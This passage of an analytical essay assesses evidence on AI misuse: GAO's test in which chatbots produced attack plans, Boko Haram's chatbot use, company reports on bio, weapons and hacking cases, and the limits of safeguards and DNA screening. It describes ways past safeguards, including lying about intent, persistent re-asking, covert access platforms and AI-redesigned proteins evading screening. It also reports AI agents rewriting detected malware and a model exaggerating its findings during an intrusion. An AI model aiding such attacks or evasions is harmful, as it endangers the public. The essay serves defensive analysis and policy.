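Still, the chatbots plausibly saved time, which matters to an attacker who has to avoid attention. Suppose an attack takes 12 weeks to prepare, eight of them spent on planning, with a 5% chance each week that somebody notices and stops it. The attacker then has a 54% chance of finishing the preparation. If a chatbot cuts the planning to a few hours, leaving about four weeks of work, the chance rises to 81%. The real benefit might be smaller, since reading at home draws less attention than buying materials, and the company that runs the chatbot might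 notice the conversation.

The companies had little success detecting misuse in this test. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

### The companies' replies

All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic said it assumes any single protection can fail and therefore uses several layers. It also asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign accounts and moderates differently.

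Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the models as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The public was using these models in the spring, and a real attacker could have used them too, although they were old by November.

OpenAI gave the most detailed reply. It complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. It reviewed 325 responses and reran the requests on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. The company said that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies and that Astra refused those prompts. GAO's report contains no independent check of this.

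Three bad responses out of 325 would be a failure rate of less than 1%. Walsh describes a similar record at one company, whose representatives reviewed more than 300 prompts and said that about a third received harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something safer. Walsh replied that the investigators still got what they were after. The company and Walsh can both be right, because an attacker can keep asking. If each request independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, 300 requests give a 95% chance of at least one success.

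GAO's critics and defenders are partly arguing about different things. The lack of a comparison with internet search weakens the claim that chatbots make attacks more likely. But the safeguards still failed, since OpenAI says its models should refuse when the context shows illicit intent, even if they could properly give someone else the same information.

### How Boko Haram used AI

GAO's investigators only pretended to be planning attacks. Boko Haram has been fighting the Nigerian state since 2009 and now has two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and JAS. *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University published on 10 July 2026, examines how both factions use AI. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan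 Attacks*.

The former members said that both factions used several commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates this use back to 2023. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), the leaders set up dedicated teams and allowed only trusted, trained operators to use the tools. Trainers from other countries helped members learn to use them.

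Former fighters told Juelich that they had asked AI chatbots for help with captured weapons, explosives, logistics, planning raids and avoiding detection, and had used them to review missions afterwards. They said they had got past some of the chatbots' safeguards, sometimes by lying about why they wanted the information.

The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one of them as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." AI could plausibly help in this way. The novices in the Active Site laboratory trial could repeat a failed task as often as time allowed, but someone who makes a mistake with explosives may not get a second try. Advice that prevents the first mistake is therefore more valuable with explosives, but wrong advice that sounds right is also far more dangerous.

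Juelich says that AI adoption has been much faster and more systematic than researchers thought. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, had described AI use by terrorist groups in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication", citing a report that ISWAP used AI to edit videos and written messages. The two accounts may differ partly because they drew on different evidence. Propaganda videos are public, but a conversation about how to plan a raid stays private unless a participant describes it.

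### How far to trust the interviews

Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade. *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), an article carried by MCAC, reports her saying that it took a lot of trust-building to persuade people to talk. She did 57 interviews with 27 people, so she spoke to most of them more than once or to some of them many times, which makes it easier to notice when a story changes. Members of two rival factions also gave accounts that agreed, which makes pure invention less likely.

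But the interviews rely on memory, and Juelich had no chat logs to check them against. A former member might exaggerate the group's sophistication, or credit AI with an idea that came from a commander. People can also misjudge how much a chatbot helps them, as the volunteers' shifting opinions in the Active Site trial suggest.

The sample is also a problem because it includes only people who left the group, survived and were willing to talk to a researcher. A bomb-maker who trusted a wrong answer may have died, so the interviews could overstate how often the advice was good. They could also miss newer uses that only current members know about. The 27 people interviewed are far too few, and too carefully chosen, to show what share of Boko Haram's fighters had any contact with AI.

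It is also uncertain when the fighters were interviewed. Small Wars Journal puts most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner puts them in 2025 and 2026. The dates matter because models improved a great deal over those years, and they affect which models the fighters could have been describing.

### Did AI make the group deadlier?

ISWAP became more effective during this period. It overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025, according to Good Governance Africa's *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (2025). That report links the group's resurgence to better logistics, reorganisation, drones and foreign fighters. AI could have contributed to some of these changes, but the group could also have made these gains without it.

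One former ISWAP member told Juelich that analysis with AI had taught the group to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle. Commanders have often learned that lesson from experience, and ISWAP also had foreign fighters who could have taught it. To find out what AI added, a researcher would have to compare similar raids planned with and without it. That might be possible because the leaders restricted access to AI, so some units presumably had trained operators and others didn't. But if the leaders gave AI to their best units first, those units would have done better even without it.

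Nobody has published an estimate of how many of Boko Haram's attacks or killings depended on AI. The group was killing large numbers of people long before chatbots existed. If AI increased deaths from the group's attacks by 5%, the harm would be serious but almost impossible to detect, because the death toll varies widely from year to year.

The secrecy around the tools may also limit their value. If only a few trusted people may use a chatbot, a fighter with an urgent problem has to reach one of them first. *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) discusses both the problems terrorist groups have with AI and its potential to make them more deadly. According to a news report quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, other analysts and US officials doubt that AI will transform terrorism overnight, because such groups usually adopt technology cautiously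 and selectively. Boko Haram seems to have adopted AI more quickly, but it is only one group, and it has territory, money and a long war to fight. A small cell in a European city would have fewer people to train and fewer chances to learn from its failures.

### Attacks by individuals

Lone attackers have used chatbots too. On 1 January 2025, a US soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. But he already had extensive military training as a member of the special forces, so it is hard to tell what the chatbot added.

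A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and prosecutors charged a student with murder. The evidence includes the student's conversations with ChatGPT. In April 2026, before the student had gone on trial, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the help that ChatGPT had allegedly given. Lawyers for one victim's family said they intended to sue the company. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged violence.

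Prosecutors can convict a gunman without settling how much ChatGPT helped him, by proving that he fired the shots with the necessary intent. A lawsuit against OpenAI could address uplift more directly, since the family would normally have to show that the company's conduct helped cause the death. The obvious defence, which OpenAI's reply points to, is that the attacker could have found the same facts with a search engine. Even if a court rejected that defence, its decision would concern one attacker and wouldn't show how often a chatbot's help is decisive.

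The number of such cases seems to be growing. Broekaert and Webber found that the number of documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal. The plotters used AI to learn faster, do research and get step-by-step guidance.

This increase is weaker evidence of uplift than it looks, because chatbot use was growing across the whole population at the same time. Suppose 10% of plotters used a chatbot in the first year and 30% in the second. The number of plots involving AI would triple even if the total number of plots stayed the same and AI helped nobody. Police may also have become more likely to search for chatbot records and mention them in public. A better test would be whether plotters who used AI got further, or caused more harm, than similar plotters who didn't.

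### Ordinary violence and the scale of the risk

Terrorists and lone attackers already use AI, and GAO's test indicates that commercial chatbots do not reliably withhold useful help. It is unknown how many attacks or deaths AI has added, and none of this evidence includes the comparison between attacks with and without AI that an estimate would need.

Walsh told Cybernews that "this isn't AI coming for us" but people finding it easier to harm one another. That supports the view that misuse is the more immediate danger, at least for physical violence, but it doesn't establish that misuse has the largest expected harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the deadliest terrorist attack in history, killed nearly 3,000 people, and it would take more than 300 attacks on that scale to kill a million.

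AI might also affect how many people attempt an attack, which neither GAO nor Juelich measured. In a March 2026 letter asking GAO to study AI and terrorism, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that extremists can use AI to cheaply produce large volumes of tailored propaganda, making it easier to radicalise people. For simple attacks such as shootings, easier radicalisation could matter more than better instructions.

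Boko Haram could also matter for reasons other than conventional attacks. Juelich found that the group's enthusiasm for AI went along with openness to mass-casualty weapons. Boko Haram has already organised teams to put technical questions to AI models. If a future model could help such a team through the laboratory work that Aum Shinrikyo failed at, the group could use it without building a new organisation.

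## Misuse that AI companies have detected

Juelich had to rely on what former fighters remembered asking chatbots, but an AI company can read the actual conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fake dating apps to missile software. Only one of these cases, an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into another model, involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

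### How a company finds misuse

Classifiers, programs that scan conversations for signs of harmful use, do much of the first screening. They block some requests and flag others. A flag alone is weak evidence of misuse because attackers are so rare. If ten of 10 million conversations came from attackers, a classifier that caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag about ten dangerous conversations and 10,000 harmless ones.

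Investigators therefore look at what else an account has done and which other accounts share its infrastructure. They compare this with public reports on known groups to try to work out who is responsible. The answer is often uncertain. Anthropic had "high confidence" that two units using Claude for surveillance were associated with Iranian security bodies, but only "medium confidence" that a Chinese monitoring operation was the work of a contractor rather than the state itself. The company then bans the accounts, adjusts its classifiers and may alert the authorities or other developers. Sometimes the first clue comes from outside the company, as when a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

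A company can lose track of a project once the user has what they need. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't shut it down. Resellers can also hide who is using an account. A company can't see what people do with a rival's model, or with an open-weight model on their own computers.

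### The five biological cases

The scientists in all five biological cases were working researchers, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Partly for that reason, it does not name their countries or institutions.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work might help vaccine developers, but a military research institute was going to do it. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform later sent sensitive biology requests to other, more permissive models. The research also continued,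 and Claude helped edit the write-up of its results.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The results could help doctors recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain. Because of the classifiers on stronger models, all the conversations took place on the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly "clerical", but it included ideas for studies and their design, which few scientists would call clerical.

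In a third case, Claude Opus 5 did more. In about an hour, it drafted a whole grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The draft included the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The classifiers let this through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. Both researchers worked on state-supported programmes and described largely medical goals, such as new painkillers. One told Claude to keep the identity of some molecules vague in progress reports. That could be a sign of a secret weapons programme, or of a scientist protecting unpublished work. The classifiers mostly allowed these projects because they are designed to stop novices from getting help with known weapons.

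Anthropic established that people evaded its restrictions to do dual-use research, but in none of the five cases did it establish the harmful intent that misuse requires. This is still worrying, because a scientist can contribute to a weapon without knowing it. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. An AI company reading their messages might have found no hostile intent.

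Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so the cases are not typical of what scientists at these institutions do with Claude. The company says the cases are not evidence that a biological threat assisted by Claude is imminent. The cases also provide little evidence about novices, who are the focus of most worries about bioterrorism.

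### Six weapons projects

Military intent is much clearer in the six conventional-weapons cases that Anthropic reports.

| Who used Claude | For what | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Probable freelancers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation, with some code on real circuit boards |
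| A researcher in China linked to military institutes | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions, including a scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan |
| A person in China linked to a defence manufacturer | Plans for a defence against torpedoes | A technical proposal of more than 200 pages |
| A procurement manager in Moscow | Buying restricted goods through other countries | Quotes, tender documents and at least one order described as shipped |
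| A defence intelligence writer in China | Research on a foreign microwave weapon and its suppliers | Reports meant for senior officials |

The people in the first four projects already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude replaced programmers they would otherwise have needed. The Yemeni group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. When the rocket test failed, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Amodei fears this kind of help in biology.

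There is no evidence that the Yemeni group ended up with a working weapon, but it had already built simulation tools that don't depend on Claude, so it could continue after the ban.

People may disagree about whether all six cases are misuse. Anthropic's rules prohibit weapons development, but protecting ships from torpedoes is a normal task for a navy. The Russian drone project is easier to condemn because its designers wanted the drones to choose human targets and attack without a person's approval.

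Anthropic tested its models on simulated military tasks to find out what they could contribute to such work, and published the results in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). In one test, a model wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle and could revise it over 12 launches. In another, a model had to work out, without searching the internet, where a photograph was taken.

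| Model | Hits on a parked, highly visible vehicle | Hits on a moving vehicle | Hits across all nine settings | Median error in locating a photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% | 181 km |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% | 37 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% | 47 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 385 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | 384 km |

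No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys. Each percentage for a single setting is based on 60 launches, but the model made only five separate attempts at writing the software for them. Opus 5's lead over Mythos Preview on the parked vehicle could therefore easily be luck, but the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is too wide to dismiss as luck.

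The two Mythos models guessed where photographs were taken more accurately than the best players of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game. The players had a median error of 151 km, but the comparison is rough because they saw different pictures and could look around the scene.

Kimi K3 did poorly at steering the drone into a vehicle, but in an easier test it dropped a payload within five metres of a stationary target on 83% of flights. The tests were entirely simulated and did not measure uplift directly, so they can't show how much time or skill the Yemeni group saved.

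### Spies and thieves

The best-known case of AI-assisted hacking is an espionage campaign that Anthropic announced in November 2025 it had disrupted. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic said that AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack.

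The announcement met with a lot of doubt. Security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that other defenders would need to check the story or look for the same intruders. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious research to get open-weight models regulated out of existence. Anthropic had admitted that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

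A figure like 80–90% is also hard to interpret. If an attack takes 1,000 commands and a person types 100 of them, AI has done 90% of the work by that count. But the person may have chosen the target, noticed that a stolen password was false and decided what to copy, and the attack might have failed without those decisions.

Anthropic published technical traces for several of its 2026 cases. The largest espionage case involves a group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They took email records from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

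The group used AI at every stage of the campaign, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it. People still chose the targets and adjusted the automated workflows. Anthropic doesn't estimate what percentage of the work AI did this time. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026, so the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic.

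Criminals used AI even more freely. Anthropic links several break-ins to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

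CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* sums up the company's main conclusion, but these two cases support it only weakly. Midnight Blizzard was already a state-level group, and ShinyHunters carried out huge thefts before AI agents could hack well. A lone French-speaking activist who used Claude against 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations is a better example. The activist got into at least 14 of them and built a searchable site exposing people connected with a political movement. However, it is unclear how skilled the activist was beforehand.

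More automation doesn't always mean more damage. Anthropic notes that in several of its most serious cases a person directed every step.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's behaviour to a public catalogue of hacking techniques. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of these accounts, or 67.3%, used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move through a network after breaking in.

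Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The score adds together the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Adding them means an account with no known victim can still score highly. This is useful for deciding whom to investigate, but the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed or measure the harm done.

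Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. In principle, it could explain the whole rise. Suppose there are always 1,000 low-risk attackers and 500 dangerous ones. If the company catches 10% of each group in the first six months, a third of those it catches are dangerous. If it then catches 25% of the dangerous group and still 10% of the low-risk group, the dangerous share rises to 56%, although the attackers haven't changed.

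Attackers' behaviour may also have changed, since accounts increasingly used AI for tasks inside a victim's network. But the 832 accounts are only the banned ones with enough detail to analyse, and nobody knows how well they represent attackers in general.

The study also found that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI has made skill less important. That may be right, but to confirm it, researchers would need the same figures for attackers who don't use AI. The number of techniques is also a poor measure of danger. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used, but it received the maximum score of 100 because it had AI link the stages of an attack with little human help.

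### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has found many of the same kinds of people misusing ChatGPT. In August 2026 it banned the accounts of a scam operation in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The same month, it banned Russian accounts that had used a fake index of national "sovereignty" to spread propaganda, according to Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026).

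OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers two more influence campaigns. Iranian accounts used ChatGPT to polish articles attributed to seven invented journalists, and real news outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. A Russian group ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI rated the Russian campaign five on a six-point scale of impact and had never disrupted one with a higher rating.

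Yet the Russians had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Their biggest success seems to have come from impersonation, an old trick. They said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring a divisive Ukrainian nationalist. News of one event reached Poland, where a member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on the nationalist's admirers. So even when a campaign that uses AI reaches many people, AI may not be the reason.

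The same operators took credit for events they hadn't caused, which is a problem for any company that learns about an attack from the attacker's own messages. Anthropic, for instance, could not verify the Russian drone builders' claims that they had government funding. In Anthropic's nine influence cases, most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, which suggests that producing propaganda is much easier than getting people to read it.

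In February 2026, Google reported frequent attempts to copy its models, but it had not seen state hackers or influence operators gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Many of the cases in Anthropic's September report happened later, so Google's more cautious assessment doesn't necessarily contradict it.

### How much weight the reports can bear

Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The reports can therefore show that a kind of misuse has happened, such as a group using Claude to work on missile guidance, but not how common it is. To estimate the rate of misuse, an outsider would also need to know how many people use the models and what share of misuse the company catches.

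The companies also have their own interests. A story about spies relying on Claude makes the product sound powerful. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, accuses seven of them of illicitly copying its models, and argues that democracies should protect their lead in computer chips. But admitting that its product helped a missile programme is embarrassing for a company, and Anthropic acknowledges several failures of its safeguards. A company could exaggerate some threats and keep quiet about others. Outsiders can check very little of what the companies report, especially in biology, where even the countries involved are secret.

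The biggest gap in this evidence, as in GAO's test, is the lack of a comparison group. Anthropic says it judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but nobody knows how long the thieves who stole login tokens in 34 hours would have needed with ordinary hacking tools. Researchers could compare a group's operations before and after it adopted AI, though its skills and targets may also have changed over that period.

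### States, criminals and missing terrorists

The actors in the September report include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. States appear in almost every category, as hackers, propagandists, weapons developers and secret police. Criminals can affect large numbers of people too. One Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and talked to at least 25,000 people through them in two weeks.

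Anthropic's list doesn't include terrorist groups. The nearest case may be the missile work in northern Yemen. Anthropic doesn't name the group behind it, but the Houthis, whom the United States designates as a terrorist organisation, control most of that area. If it was the Houthis, the group is more like a government with an army than the lone attacker or small cell in most accounts of AI terrorism.

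The companies' evidence supports a warning about hostile states and criminals much more than one about terrorists. But it is only weak evidence that terrorists aren't trying, because one person asking a few questions is harder to notice than a state programme whose many staff use AI daily for months. Suppose terrorists made five serious attempts a year to get biological help from AI, and Anthropic had a 20% chance of detecting each one. Anthropic would still have about a 47% chance of detecting none over nine months.

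The companies may also have missed terrorist use or chosen not to publish it. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that the group had used chatbots including Claude.

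## How far safeguards and defences limit misuse

An attacker who gets help from an AI model still has to obtain materials, avoid the police and do damage faster than doctors or engineers can contain it. The danger from misuse depends on both what the model can do and how many attackers these obstacles stop.

### Protections the AI company controls

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals stop people who ask openly and then give up, a group that may include many impulsive attackers. They are much less effective against persistent people, because a model usually can't check who is asking or why. In the GAO test, all four chatbots refused some requests at first but later helped.

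Many developers therefore add filters, such as Anthropic's classifiers. In early 2025 Anthropic tested its filters with 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. These prompts worked 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters barely increased refusals for ordinary users, but they raised computing costs by about 24%.

People are harder to stop than a fixed set of prompts because they learn from each failure. When Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its safeguards, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels. AISI reported in December 2025 that its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took them about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Better filters evidently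 slow expert attackers considerably, and a longer attempt gives the company more chances to notice.

Account monitoring can catch someone whose requests seem innocent individually. But a ban often comes after the user has received help, as it did with the missile group in Yemen.

Vetted access limits a model's riskiest abilities to approved people or organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. This lets a vaccine laboratory do work that the public version would block. No developer seems to have published a test of how often an impostor would pass its checks. Insiders are harder to screen out. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax mailer, was an established biodefence researcher and would probably have passed such checks. Approved users can also share or lose their login details.

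These protections are much rarer among specialised AI tools for biology. Only 3% of 375 such tools surveyed had any safeguards, according to a campaign letter described in EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026).

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to turn the design into physical genetic material, and most laboratories buy theirs from specialist suppliers. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, as Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. This screening works whether the customer got the idea from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

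*Beyond sequence similarity* points out that screening can rule out known hazards and close variants of them, but it cannot establish that an order is safe, which is its purpose. It can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in the database, and it sometimes flags harmless sequences from regulated organisms.

In the main practical test, nucleic acid suppliers offered almost no protection against misuse. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that researchers posing as a nonexistent organisation with no laboratory placed an order that suppliers should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it. They included 12 of the 13 tested suppliers that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. A buyer would still have needed considerable skill to do anything dangerous with the material.

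#### The Microsoft study

AI could make this worse by redesigning a dangerous protein so that it no longer looks like the original. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*. They used AI design tools to produce many thousands of altered versions of proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. Some programs caught far more than others, and thousands of variants went undetected.

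The software's makers then worked with the researchers on patches. Afterwards, the programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The work took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would function. An attacker would also have to find out which of the 3% that get through work, and that requires laboratory skill.

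A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four recently patched programs on much shorter pieces of the altered sequences, which are harder to detect. Two programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of genetic code, without further changes. The other two improved after an upgrade. These results suggest that good software can keep up with today's design tools, at least for variants of known threats. But the software only helps if suppliers use it, and people still have to check suspicious customers.

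#### What the law requires

No law in force in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union yet makes every supplier of synthetic DNA and RNA screen its orders. The United States has gone furthest. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a certified supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

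The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers vouched for their own compliance. It also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, apart from limited offline use. But the rules won't take full effect until October 2027, and they don't apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so they are unlikely to cover a lone attacker.

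Some suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but Gammack, who works in the industry, says checks cost money and delay orders, so a company that skips them may win the sale. That is why many suppliers want a law requiring them. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter for mandatory screening that their leaders signed in June 2026, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Bills are before both chambers of Congress.

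Biosecurity experts have given the American policy qualified praise. Kevin Esvelt thinks it will make DNA harder to misuse but finds some of its wording vague, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers don't have to replace or buy back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly.

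Britain has only non-binding guidance on screening synthetic DNA. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country. In August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, perhaps an amendment to an existing law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

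The EU is moving towards screening requirements, according to a press release from EIN Presswire. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act includes new biosecurity safeguards. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* (2026) reports that the Commission published the proposal in December 2025, but that full negotiations between the EU's institutions had not begun by June 2026.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids may adopt American screening standards to keep selling to American customers. But about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. An attacker could look for a supplier that isn't interested in selling to Americans.

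Partial coverage can still help if attackers don't know where the gaps are. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants policies that leave attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. At 80% coverage, an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them. An attacker who has to guess has a 20% chance of choosing such a supplier, or about 49% over three independent tries. If police stop the attacker after the first flagged order, the chance stays at 20%.

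### Policing and emergency response

The police can stop attackers who never order DNA or use a chatbot, but first they need a reason to investigate. Online conversations, suspicious purchases and tips from worried relatives can provide one. A careful loner leaves them less to find than a large group. Nobody can reliably estimate the share of biological plots that police stop, because nobody can count the ones that stay secret.

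Borders are a weak point in defences against biological misuse. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, which says past interceptions have depended more on luck than on planning.

The risk of being caught afterwards may deter states and some organised groups, but probably not someone who expects to die. Biological attacks can also be very hard to trace. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later traced the outbreak to an accidental release from a military weapons programme, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts.

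If prevention fails, a fast response can still save many lives. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people, doctors gave 32,000 people preventive antibiotics. But anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, and an effective drug already existed. Doctors would have neither advantage against a new contagious virus.

In a cyberattack, defenders can disconnect machines, cancel stolen passwords and restore data from backups. The main weakness is that they have to notice the intruder first, and many small organisations have nobody watching at night.

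### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove any filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can't monitor conversations, ban users or recall the copies.

Refusals, filters, monitoring and vetted access depend on the AI company, while DNA screening and policing don't. If each of these six protections independently stopped half of the attackers it faced, about 1.6% would get past them all. With an open-weight model, only DNA screening and policing remain, and 25% would get through, 16 times as many. This is a rough calculation, because the real percentages are unknown and an attacker skilled enough to evade one protection is probably better at evading the others. But DNA screening clearly matters more once attackers can avoid every check on the model.

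Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the gap at about four months in May 2026, and in July AISI estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the gap holds, people will be able to download a model with similar dangerous abilities less than a year after a closed model is released. A closed model released on the day of the new American DNA policy would have an open-weight equivalent between March and June 2027, at least four months before the policy takes full effect.

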